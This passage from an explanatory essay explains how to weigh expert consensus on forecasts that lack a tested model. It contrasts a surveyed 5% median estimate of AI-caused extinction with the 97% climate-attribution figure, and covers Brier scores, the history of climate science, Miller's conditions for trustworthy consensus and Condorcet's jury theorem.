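# How to weigh expert consensus on forecasts that have no established model

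## What expert consensus means, and how forecasts are scored

Expert consensus is wide agreement on a claim among people with relevant specialist knowledge. Most people cannot check for themselves whether a vaccine works or a bridge will hold, so they rely on what specialists agree about, as do governments and courts. Specialists have usually been able to test such claims. But some claims are about future events that have never happened, and nobody has a tested way to estimate their odds. Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is one such event. Experts have been surveyed about it, and readers have to decide how much weight to give the results.

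Two percentages that sound alike can measure different things. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) examined the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers. Of those that took a position on the cause of global warming, 97.1% agreed that humans are causing it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) asked AI researchers how probable they thought it was that future advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%.

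The two percentages measure different things. The 97.1% is the share of papers that took the same side on a question about something already under way. The 5% is a probability, the median of the researchers' answers. It does not mean that 5% of AI researchers expect extinction. Nor does it mean that researchers agree on 5%, since any set of answers has a median, however much the answers differ. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, re-examined the same 1,321 answers and found that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

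The word "consensus" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. According to an article in The Conversation about the climate debate, scientists use it when several lines of evidence converge on one conclusion, while in politics it suggests a majority opinion or a negotiated position. Readers who have the political meaning in mind will mistake the climate figure for the result of a vote, and those used to the scientific one may mistake the AI figure for a measurement.

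Treating the AI figure as a measurement gives it too much authority. Someone who does this will put 5% into a cost-benefit calculation as if it were the measured failure rate of a pump. Grace and colleagues don't claim to have measured the risk. They write that there are no established methods for making these judgments well, and that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

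The opposite mistake is to dismiss the 5% because it summarises guesses. Grace and colleagues make the modest and reasonable argument that researchers who know the technology, and have watched it develop, are in a good position to make educated guesses, which belong alongside other evidence. The lack of a tested model does not make an event unlikely, and it leaves a confident 0.1% as poorly supported as a confident 30%. A reader who learns that "experts say" meant an opinion poll in one field may also assume that it means the same in climate science, and so dismiss a tested finding as opinion.

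### Established models and speculative forecasts

An established model is a quantitative account of how something works that its field accepts and that researchers have successfully tested against outcomes they did not use to build it. The testing matters most because anyone can construct a formula with enough adjustable parts to reproduce a past record exactly, so a good match with the past shows little by itself.

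Eclipses are easy to forecast. Astronomers calculate from the motions of the Earth and Moon where and when the next one will be visible, and anyone there can check the prediction by watching. If two astronomers disagree about the time, at least one of them has made a mistake that the other can find. A model can be established without giving that much certainty. A life insurer cannot tell from a mortality table which of its 60-year-old customers will die next year, but it can predict what share will and check the prediction against next year's deaths.

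A speculative forecast is a forecast of an event that has neither a close precedent nor an established model. Where close precedents exist, a forecaster can count them. For example, a doctor who doesn't know why a drug works can still record how many earlier patients recovered on it and tell the next patient that rate. A forecast of extinction caused by AI is speculative because there are no close precedents to count and no tested model to calculate from.

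Many forecasts fall between the eclipse and the extinction. A forecaster who extends a long trend in computing power has good data about the past, but may have no tested account of what keeps the trend going or when it will stop. Forecasts and measurements within a single field can also differ in how well they can be tested. An AI researcher can repeatedly measure how well a system performs on a set of programming problems, but has no comparable test for an estimate of the probability that such systems will one day disempower humanity.

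### Medians and means

People who cite a survey of speculative forecasts nearly always report a single number, usually the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are.

Suppose five people give the probability of some event as 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 19.2%. If the highest answer rises from 70% to 95%, the median stays at 5% but the mean rises to 24.2%. A few very high answers can pull the mean well above what most people said, but the median stays the same when the highest or lowest answers become more extreme.

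In the AI survey, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. One newspaper could report that AI researchers put the risk at one in twenty, another that they put it at about one in six, and both would be quoting the same answers correctly. Neither number is the "real" view of the field. A mean three times the median is a sign of a long tail of high answers, which a reader with only one of the two numbers cannot see.

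### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability forecast is hard to call right or wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been good, because events with a 20% chance should happen about one time in five. Judging forecasters therefore takes many forecasts, and there are two standard ways to do this.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 20% if about one in five of all the events they gave a 20% chance happened. If about half of them happened, the forecaster underestimated their likelihood. The same check applies to every other probability the forecaster used.

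A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns from this whether to take an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. On the other 60 days, this forecaster says 10%, and it rains on 6. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, but they separate the wetter days from the drier ones.

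The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, captures both qualities in one number. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Subtract the outcome from the stated probability, square the result, and average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Over the 100 days in the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21 and the one who tells the days apart scores 0.15. (Some writers add the squared gap for the event to the squared gap for its absence, which doubles every score. Anyone comparing scores from two places has to check that both use the same version.)

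Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 40%, and it happens. The first scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The second scores (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, which is much better, although neither thought the event more likely than not.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

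The score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second part, because it comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The first part is smallest when p equals q. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore does best to state the probability they actually believe, and gains nothing on average by exaggerating or playing safe.

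### Why one outcome says little, and why some come too late

Scores of 0.81 and 0.36 on one event are not enough to show that the second forecaster is better. Suppose the true chance was 40%, as the second forecaster said, and the first forecaster's estimate was far too low. The event would still fail to happen 60% of the time, and the first forecaster would then get the better score, 0.01 against the second's 0.16, despite having made the worse forecast.

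The remedy is to ask more questions. If the two go on to forecast twenty separate events of the same kind, with the same probabilities, the worse forecaster has the better average only about one time in twenty. This works because the events are separate. Twenty questions that all depend on one election's result are closer to a single question, since a forecaster who guessed that result correctly will look good on all of them.

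The problem is worse for unlikely events. If one person puts the risk of some catastrophe before 2100 at 1%, another puts it at 20%, and no catastrophe happens, the first forecast scores 0.0001 and the second 0.04. The first score is better, but even if the true risk had been 20%, there would have been an 80% chance of no catastrophe. The safe outcome is therefore only slight evidence for the lower estimate, and the century can't be repeated to gather more.

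An event forecast to happen by 2100 could happen early, but nobody can mark it as not having happened until 2100 is over, decades after people have made the decisions the forecast was meant to inform. If the event is human extinction and it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecast. The question behind the 5% median is even harder to score because it has no end date, so as long as AI keeps advancing, nobody can ever mark the event as not having happened. Grace and colleagues gave a different group of respondents a version limited to the next 100 years, which can be scored in 2123, and the median there was also 5%.

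Calibration and Brier scores can therefore help only indirectly with a long-range forecast. They measure how well a person, or a kind of person, has done on questions that have already resolved. No one has the data to determine whether skill at questions about next year carries over to questions about the end of the century.

### Steps in weighing a claimed consensus

A reader who hears that most experts believe something about the future can take the claim apart in this order.

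1. Find out what the agreement rests on. Climate science is the standard to compare it with, since the agreement there rests on tested models and several lines of evidence.
2. Ask whether the experts reached their views separately or took them from one another. A thousand people repeating one argument add little to the argument.
3. If there is no established model, identify what the forecasters used in its place, such as a trend, a comparison with past cases or a chain of reasoning, and judge how much weight it can carry.
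4. Read the survey itself: the exact question, who received it and who replied, and how far the answers spread around the median.
5. Look for other groups who have answered the same question. Where specialists and practised general forecasters disagree, find out what they disagree about.
6. Check how earlier forecasts by the same kinds of people turned out, on the questions that have come due.
7. Decide who counts as an expert on this particular question, which may call for knowledge that the people in the survey do not have.
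8. Combine the judgments into one estimate or range, by a method chosen before seeing which answer it gives.
9. State the result with its spread and its basis, and work out which decisions would change if the true figure were much higher or much lower.

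## How climate science reached its consensus

Climate scientists took about a century to agree that carbon dioxide (CO2) from human activity would warm the Earth. For much of that time, most specialists who had considered the idea rejected it. They changed their minds as new measurements resolved their objections one at a time. Today's agreement is based on those measurements and on models whose forecasts are old enough to check.

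### The idea and its rejection, 1859 to 1950

In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall found in his laboratory that water vapour and CO2 absorb heat radiation. Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, the ground gives off infrared radiation, and these gases absorb some of it before it can escape to space. (Eunice Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist, had shown three years earlier that CO2 in a glass tube heats up in sunlight. Scientists ignored the result.)

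In 1896, Svante Arrhenius, a Swedish scientist who wanted to explain the ice ages, calculated how changes in the amount of CO2 would affect the temperature. He estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the Earth by 5–6°C. He thought industry would take about three thousand years to double it, and he did not see the warming as a problem.

A few years later another Swede, Knut Ångström, published what looked like a refutation. His assistant had sent infrared radiation through a tube of CO2, reduced the amount of gas by a third, and found that hardly any more radiation got through. The gas already seemed to be blocking all the radiation it could. Water vapour also appeared to block the same wavelengths, so adding CO2 should have made no difference.

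The American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026) explains that Ångström had treated the atmosphere as a single slab. Radiation escapes to space from the thin upper layers, which contain very little water vapour. Extra CO2 raises the height from which it escapes. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the planet warms until as much energy leaves as arrives. Arrhenius replied with part of this argument, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. In 1931 the physicist E. O. Hulburt calculated that doubling CO2 would warm the planet by about 4°C, but he published in a journal that few meteorologists read. In 1951 the American Meteorological Society's standard reference work still described the theory as abandoned.

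That was an expert consensus, and it was wrong. It relied heavily on crude laboratory measurements that almost nobody had reason to repeat, because so few people worked on the question. Researchers learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than fifty years after Arrhenius's paper, according to *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (Physics Today, 1997).

The best-known dissenter of the period was Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather as a hobby. In 1938 he argued that CO2 had risen by about 10% in a century and had already warmed the world. Most meteorologists disbelieved him for decent reasons. The old CO2 measurements were unreliable, and his calculation left out the heat that rising air carries upwards. Callendar was right that CO2 warms the climate, but he mistakenly thought he had proved that it was already doing so. Later research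 showed that most of the warming up to 1940 had natural causes.

### The measurements that changed opinion

Physicists measured infrared absorption much more precisely in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because the American military wanted to know how infrared radiation travels through air. They found that the broad bands in Ångström's data were clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the important CO2 lines did not exactly coincide with the water vapour lines. Gilbert Plass used the new data and an early computer to calculate how radiation passes through each layer of the atmosphere. In 1956 he reported that doubling CO2 would raise temperatures by 3–4°C. His figure was rough, since he ignored changes in water vapour and clouds, but his work refuted the claim that extra CO2 could have no effect.

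Many scientists still expected the oceans to absorb the extra CO2. The oceanographer Roger Revelle realised that the chemistry of seawater prevents this. As the surface water takes up CO2, it becomes more acidic, which pushes much of the gas back into the air. The surface layer could absorb only about a tenth of what a simple calculation had suggested.

Nobody yet knew for certain that CO2 was rising. Readings varied so much with the wind and with nearby factories and forests that one leading authority thought reliable estimates almost hopeless. Charles David Keeling disagreed. He took very precise measurements in Antarctica and on the Mauna Loa volcano in Hawaii, far from local sources, and by 1960 he could report that CO2 was rising about as fast as one would expect if most industrial emissions were staying in the air. The concentration rose from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334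 in 1979. Carbon from coal and oil is so old that it contains no radioactive carbon-14. The chemist Hans Suess had already detected this old carbon in recent tree wood, which showed that at least some of the extra CO2 came from fossil fuels.

The size of the warming was harder to settle. In 1963 Fritz Möller found that the calculated change in surface temperature depended so heavily on the assumptions that he called the CO2 theory "very questionable". Carbon Brief's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science* describes how Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald resolved the problem. Earlier calculations had concentrated on radiation, but they calculated the energy balance for a whole column of air, including the heat that rising air carries up from the surface. They also held relative humidity fixed, so that warmer air contained more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.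 In their calculation, doubling CO2 warmed the surface by 2.36°C.

Their calculation also gave a pattern that others could look for. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021) explains that extra CO2 warms the lower atmosphere and cools the upper atmosphere, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both. Satellites and balloons have since recorded cooling in the stratosphere, the layer above about 11 km. Ozone loss caused some of that cooling, so the pattern is more useful as evidence that a brighter sun didn't cause the warming than as a measure of CO2's effect.

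In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked nine scientists, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, to check the whole argument. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, reviewed the available models, the more realistic of which gave between 2°C and 3.5°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The scientists looked for anything that might cancel the warming, such as an increase in low cloud, and found nothing strong enough. They estimated the warming at about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. They warned that the oceans might delay it by decades, so people who waited to see it might wait too long.

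The World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago* (2019) notes that when the group wrote this, the world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century. The group therefore could not have been fitting a theory to a warming trend.

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess the published research. In its first assessment, in 1990, the panel said that the observed warming could still be largely natural. In 1995 it found "a discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it judged it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, and in 2007 "very likely". (The IPCC attaches a probability range to such terms.) In 2013 it said human influence was "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause, and in 2021 it called it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet.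 Over those three decades the record grew longer and the warming came to exceed natural variation.

### What a climate model contains

The simplest climate model is a budget. Suppose a change in the atmosphere traps F extra watts over each square metre of the Earth. Climate scientists call F the forcing. The planet warms until it radiates the extra energy away, and if each degree of warming sends λ more watts per square metre to space, then

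final warming = F / λ

Doubling CO2 gives a forcing, F, of about 3.7 watts per square metre. If nothing changed except the temperature, λ would be about 3.2 and the warming about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting snow and ice leave darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. These feedbacks lower λ. At a λ of about 1.2, the same forcing gives roughly 3°C. Scientists know F quite well. Charney and colleagues already trusted their value to within 25%, because others had tested the radiation calculations against laboratory measurements. Most of the uncertainty is in λ, and clouds are its largest source.

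A full-scale model, called a general circulation model, divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and works forward in short time steps. At each step it calculates how air, water and heat move between the boxes. The equations conserve energy, mass and momentum, so heat that leaves one box must enter another or escape to space. The model calculates the amount of warming from these equations instead of taking it as an input.

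Some important processes are too small for the grid. A grid box may be 100 km across, while a cloud may be 1 km across or less. Modellers therefore use simplified formulas, called parameterisations, to estimate the cloud in each box from averages such as the box's humidity and temperature. They set some of the numbers in these formulas by comparing the results with observations, which is called tuning.

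A tuned model's match with the climate of the past century is therefore weak evidence for the model. Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, concedes that such tuning can make a model impossible to refute, and that some scepticism would be healthy if models were the only evidence. A fairer test is to compare projections that modellers published long ago with what happened next.

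### How old projections turned out

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested past projections of global average temperature against observations. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a projected temperature and the future CO2 levels behind it. They found eleven, containing fourteen projections, the oldest from 1970, and added three more from the IPCC's first assessments. For each of the seventeen, they compared the projected rate of warming with the rate in five separate temperature records, from publication to 2017 or to the projection's end if that came earlier. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% range for the difference between the two rates included zero.

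Ten of the seventeen passed. Four had projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can miss for two reasons. The physics may be wrong, or the modeller may have guessed wrongly how much people would emit. To separate them, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the forcing, in both the projections and the observations:

implied warming for doubled CO2 = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

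By this measure, fourteen of the seventeen passed. Climate modellers don't claim to know future energy policy, and their projections are explicitly of the form "if emissions do this, temperature will do that", so the correction is fair, even if it can look like an excuse. The fourteen are the better guide to whether the physics was right, though the ten are more useful for judging how well someone in 1988 could have learned how warm 2017 would be.

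The most famous of these projections is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, the year Hansen testified to Congress about warming. It projected about 54% more warming than occurred. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because the scenario included too much methane and too many halocarbons (industrial gases that include the chemicals behind ozone loss). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model was roughly 20% too sensitive, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Wrong emissions account for a little over half of the error.

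Hausfather and colleagues also scored each projection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. The average score was 0.69 both with and without the correction for emissions, although the correction made more of the projections consistent with the observations.

Several models from the 1970s did well partly because their errors cancelled out. They ignored the time the ocean takes to warm, which made them too sensitive, and they left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made their forcing too low. The seventeen projections also overlap as tests, since three came from Hansen's 1988 model and two from a 1981 paper. RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, concluded that models get things right "for mostly the right reasons", and the qualifier seems fair. Still, many of these researchers forecast steady warming when temperatures had recently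 been falling. J. S. Sawyer, for example, correctly predicted in 1972 that the world would warm by 0.6°C by 2000.

Scientists could also check predictions about where warming would be fastest. In 1980, Manabe and a colleague predicted that the Arctic would warm faster than the rest of the world, because melting ice exposes darker surfaces. Oreskes cites a 2004 Arctic assessment that found this was happening.

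### Climate sensitivity and the "hot" models

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2.

| Estimate | Warming for doubled CO2 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5–6°C | Hand calculation with crude absorption data |
| Callendar, 1938 | 2°C | Radiation only |
| Plass, 1956 | 3–4°C | Detailed radiation, no change in water vapour or clouds |
| Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | 2.36°C | One column of air, with convection and water vapour |
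| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 3°C, give or take 1.5°C | Review of several models |
| IPCC, 2013 | Likely 1.5–4.5°C | Models, observations and past climates |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C, likely 2.5–4°C | Separate lines of evidence combined |

The early figures are closer to the modern one than their methods justified, given how much they left out. The last three rows are more informative. The range stayed where Charney's group had put it for over thirty years, even though computing power and the number of scientists at work grew enormously. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment then halved the width of the likely range in 2021.

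Scientists reached their consensus by combining several kinds of evidence, not through better models alone. They studied feedbacks directly, for example by using satellites to see how clouds respond when the sea beneath them warms. They compared the warming since the nineteenth century with the forcing over the same period. They also used the last ice age and earlier warm periods to study how far temperatures had moved in response to known changes. Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined this evidence in a 2020 assessment and found a 66% range of 2.6–3.9°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide.

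The kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Warming since 1850 is weak evidence against high values, because particle pollution has hidden some of the effect of greenhouse gases and the ocean has delayed more of it. Ice-age evidence doesn't depend on modern pollution records, and it is stronger evidence against high values, since a very sensitive planet would have cooled more than it did. If three estimates each have a standard error of 1.5°C and their errors are unrelated, their average has a standard error of about 0.9°C (1.5 divided by the square root of 3), but if all three share the same error, the standard error of the average is still 1.5°C.

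Averages of climate models can have the same problem, because modelling groups borrow methods and computer code from each other. Vezér (2015), in *Aggregating Evidence in Climate Science*, argues that averaging several models can improve an estimate, but only if researchers consider how independent the models are, how skilful each one is, and whether some should count for more.

The IPCC faced this problem in its latest assessment. Modelling groups around the world run the same set of experiments so that others can compare the results. In the newest round, the models' sensitivities ranged from about 1.8°C to 5.6°C, and roughly a fifth were above 5°C. The high values came mainly from changes in how the groups represented clouds, especially over the Southern Ocean. Some of these "hot" models simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded, and one prominent model produced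 an ice age far too cold to fit the geological evidence.

For its 2013 projections, the IPCC mostly used the plain average and spread of the models, weighting them equally. If it had done the same in 2021, the hot models would have raised the projections. Instead, it adjusted its temperature projections using observed warming and the separately assessed range for climate sensitivity. Researchers can still use the hot models to study the effects of a given amount of warming, but those models no longer get equal weight in projecting how soon it will happen.

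Models of the great ice sheets are not this well tested, so researchers have also had to ask experts for their judgment about the ice sheets' future.

### What the counts of papers measured

Scientists had gathered most of this evidence before anyone counted papers. The counts show how widely scientists accept the conclusion, which is useful for the public to know, but they add no evidence about the climate. A similar count in 1951 would probably have shown that most of the few relevant papers reached the wrong conclusion.

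Oreskes published the first well-known count in 2004. She took 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 that a database returned for the phrase "global climate change", and looked for any that rejected the claim that the climate is changing at least partly because of human activity. She found none. About 20% endorsed the claim explicitly. Roughly half studied the effects of climate change and took the human cause for granted, and others dealt with methods or ancient climates and were neutral. Oreskes accepts that dissenting papers probably existed among the more than nine thousand outside her sample. If the 928 had been a random draw, finding none would put the true share of dissenting papers below about one in 300, with 95% confidence.

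The 97% figure from Cook and colleagues excludes the two-thirds of the abstracts they reviewed that took no position. Of the 3,896 that endorsed human causation, 2,910 did so only implicitly and just 64 quantified the human share. The figure therefore does not mean that 97% of papers measured humans' contribution to warming and found it to be more than half.

Richard Tol, an economist, objected that the sample was unrepresentative and that the volunteers had rated the abstracts inconsistently. When he corrected for rating errors, he got a consensus of 91%. Cook and colleagues replied that his correction implied about 300 more abstracts rejecting human causation, which nobody could find. They had also asked authors to rate their own papers, and those ratings gave 97% too. The exchange continued for several rounds, as The Conversation recounts. The reply is convincing on the 91% figure, and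 Tol himself accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation. His complaint about the sample is harder to dismiss, because any keyword search will favour some kinds of paper.

Mark Lynas and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 for papers published since 2012. Of 3,000 papers sampled at random, 2,718 were relevant, and four of those were sceptical. To get their headline figure of more than 99%, they counted papers that took no position as accepting the consensus. Without those papers, the figure is still about 99.5%. Part of the difference from Cook's 97% comes from these choices about what to count, so the two figures alone don't show that agreement grew.

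All three counts measured agreement on whether humans are warming the climate, not on how fast warming will continue, how much damage it will do or what governments should do about it.

### The 2025 dissent and the response

In March 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, recruited five researchers to review climate science, including evidence that challenges the mainstream view. They started in early April and had until 28 May to draft their report. In *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) accept that CO2 warms the climate but argue that models exaggerate the warming, that most types of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. They also suggest that scientists may have underestimated the sun's contribution to warming in the late twentieth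 century.

Most of this disagreement is about how much and how fast the climate will warm, which the counts of papers did not measure. Christy and colleagues point out that the models' sensitivities run from 1.8°C to 5.7°C and conclude that the models "offer little guidance". They are right about the spread, which climate scientists had reported themselves. But the IPCC no longer based its sensitivity range on that spread, so the criticism would have been stronger against the projections of 2013. Their claim that models produce too much warming higher in the atmosphere is better supported, since the IPCC has acknowledged this for the upper air over the tropics. For surface temperature, Hausfather and colleagues found no systematic exaggeration in the older models.

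The authors also say they chose topics that recent assessments had played down or left out. That is reasonable for a critique, but readers can't take the result as a balanced summary of the evidence. Carbon Brief asked dozens of climate scientists to review the text, including researchers whose work it cites, and counted at least 100 false or misleading statements.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own review, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare*, on 17 September 2025. Their committee considered the research since 2009 and more than 200 public comments, and concluded that the evidence of harm from human-caused greenhouse gases is "beyond scientific dispute". It also found that none of the natural causes it listed, such as changes in the sun and volcanic eruptions, could explain the warming.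 The committee members served without pay, and other experts reviewed their draft. The Academies paid for the work from their own endowments.

Neither group was a random sample of climate scientists, and counting five names against a committee would not show which group was right. Hulburt and Callendar were outnumbered too. Their critics had hardly any measurements to answer them with, but anyone can now check the five authors' claims against decades of records and published tests.

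The dispute then moved to the courts. On 30 January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views. The ruling concerns how the department chose and ran the group, not whether the group's claims about the climate are true. The judge had earlier declined to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from using the group's work, according to E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*.

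On 18 February the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, the legal basis for regulating them. When the agency proposed the withdrawal in August 2025, it argued, among other things, that the science was too uncertain. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists different grounds for the final decision: that the agency lacks the legal authority, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter, and that regulating them is costly and futile. By April, 24 states had challenged the decision, along with cities, counties and campaign groups.

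## When agreement among experts counts as evidence

In 1951 most specialists wrongly agreed that extra CO2 would not warm the Earth, and today nearly all specialists correctly agree that it does. To decide when to defer to experts, a reader needs a way to tell reliable agreement from mistaken agreement without redoing the science.

In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller treats agreement as a fact that needs an explanation. Scientists may agree on a claim because they have discovered that it is true, but Miller describes three other possibilities. They may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a stopped watch. Misleading evidence or a shared bias may have led them all to the same mistake. Or they may have decided to agree publicly, whatever they thought privately. If an outsider can rule these out, knowledge is the best remaining explanation,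 and the agreement becomes a reason to believe the claim.

Experts sometimes present a united front when they disagree. In 1956, leading geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would take over the subject if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

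Shared error can be harder to spot, because the people who agree may have different reasons for it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies could sell antacids to ulcer patients for years, but a course of antibiotics only once. These influences were unrelated, but all favoured the same mistake. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Miller uses the case against another philosopher, Aviezer Tucker, who had argued that knowledge is the best explanation of agreement in a large group with no common interest or bias.

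### Miller's three conditions

Miller's first condition is social calibration, which means that the experts use their terms in the same way and accept the same standards of evidence. Otherwise they may only seem to agree. In 1994, countries at a United Nations population conference in Cairo agreed on a document that left terms such as "family planning" and "women's empowerment" open to different readings. Experts can still reach a real consensus on one matter while disagreeing about others. Physicists argue about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same equations.

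The second condition, apparent consilience of evidence, is that the agreement rests on several kinds of evidence, gathered by different methods, that all seem to support the same conclusion. If different types of microscope show the same pattern in a sample, a fault in one of them probably didn't cause it. Miller asks only for apparent consilience because scientists have no single accepted way to weigh one kind of evidence against another. An outsider can still ask whether the experts are ignoring evidence that seems to contradict them.

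The third condition is social diversity, which means that the people who agree should differ in the things that might sway them, such as who pays them, where they work and what they would like to be true. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study that all fit together. If tobacco companies were then found to have helped fund every study, their money would explain the agreement better than knowledge would.

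In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports that the philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks that diversity helps a community consider all the evidence but that strict methods of assessment could do the same. Miller replies that even strict methods leave room for judgment, and that people's backgrounds shape their judgment. Whoever is right, diversity is useful to outsiders because they can find out who paid for a study even if they can't tell whether its statistics are sound.

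Experts can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, so the result is a matter of more or less trust.

### Why criticism by different people earns trust

Naomi Oreskes, the historian of science who made the 2004 count of climate papers, reaches a similar view from a different starting point. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, she argues that scientists have no single method that guarantees correct results, but gives two reasons for trusting them anyway. First, they spend their careers studying the world, so they have a record that others can check, much as a householder checks a plumber's references. Second, they criticise each other's work in peer review, at conferences, and when they try to build on each other's findings, which makes it harder for one person's biases to decide the result.

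Criticism works only if somebody is inclined to make it, and people with the same background tend to share assumptions that none of them questions. Scientists can also compare only the theories that someone has thought of. Miller cites research on biologists who pictured the egg as passive and the sperm as active, and so overlooked the egg's part in fertilisation. Oreskes notes that the IPCC looks for authors from different countries and backgrounds, partly for political reasons but also because diversity helps to expose mistakes.

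Consensus is only one of five things Oreskes looks for. Radsken's *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era* quotes her as also listing diversity, method, evidence and values.

### "Consensus" or "convergence of evidence"

In 2025 Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, proposed that policymakers say "convergence of evidence" instead of "scientific consensus", because he wanted a term that refers to the evidence. As the anthropologist John Hawks summarises the argument in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, the public hears "consensus" as the result of an opinion poll, so an opponent can discredit it by finding a few scientists who disagree.

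Hawks doubts that replacing "consensus" with "convergence" would help. Scientists usually speak of convergence within one discipline, where researchers have often trained under the same advisers, applied to the same funders and answered to the same reviewers. They may therefore choose similar tests, and their results may converge because of how the field works. Hawks prefers the older word "consilience", which the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used for agreement between different kinds of evidence. Darwin's case for evolution, for example, drew on animal breeding, geology and the distribution of species. Dropping "consensus" would also have a drawback, since research that Hawks mentions has found that many people are more receptive to a scientific idea when they hear that scientists agree on it.

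Hawks is right that a new name can't make evidence independent, but Thorp's term is still useful as a check. A reader can investigate the claim that "the evidence converges on human-caused warming." The median expert does put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5%, but it would be false to say that the evidence converges on that number.

### How much numbers add

If one expert can be wrong, it seems that a thousand who agree should be much safer. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this is true. Suppose that the members of a group vote on a yes-or-no question, that each has the same chance of being right, which is better than even, and that whether one person is right has no bearing on whether another is. Condorcet's jury theorem states that a majority is then more likely to be right the larger the group, and that its chance of being right approaches 100%. (The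 group needs an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

If three people are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 people this rises to 75%, and with 101 people to 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Adding people makes the majority more reliable only if each person is right more than half the time.

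Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that a secret ballot does not ensure it, because voters who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence. Suppose all 101 people read the same report. Four times out of five the report is sound, and each reader has a 70% chance of being right. One time in five it is misleading, and that chance falls to 20%. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). The majority is right only about 80% of the time, even with a million more readers, because it is nearly always wrong when the report is misleading.

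A similar limit applies to numerical estimates. Suppose N people estimate the same quantity, the variance of each person's error (roughly, its average squared size) is σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the error in their average is then

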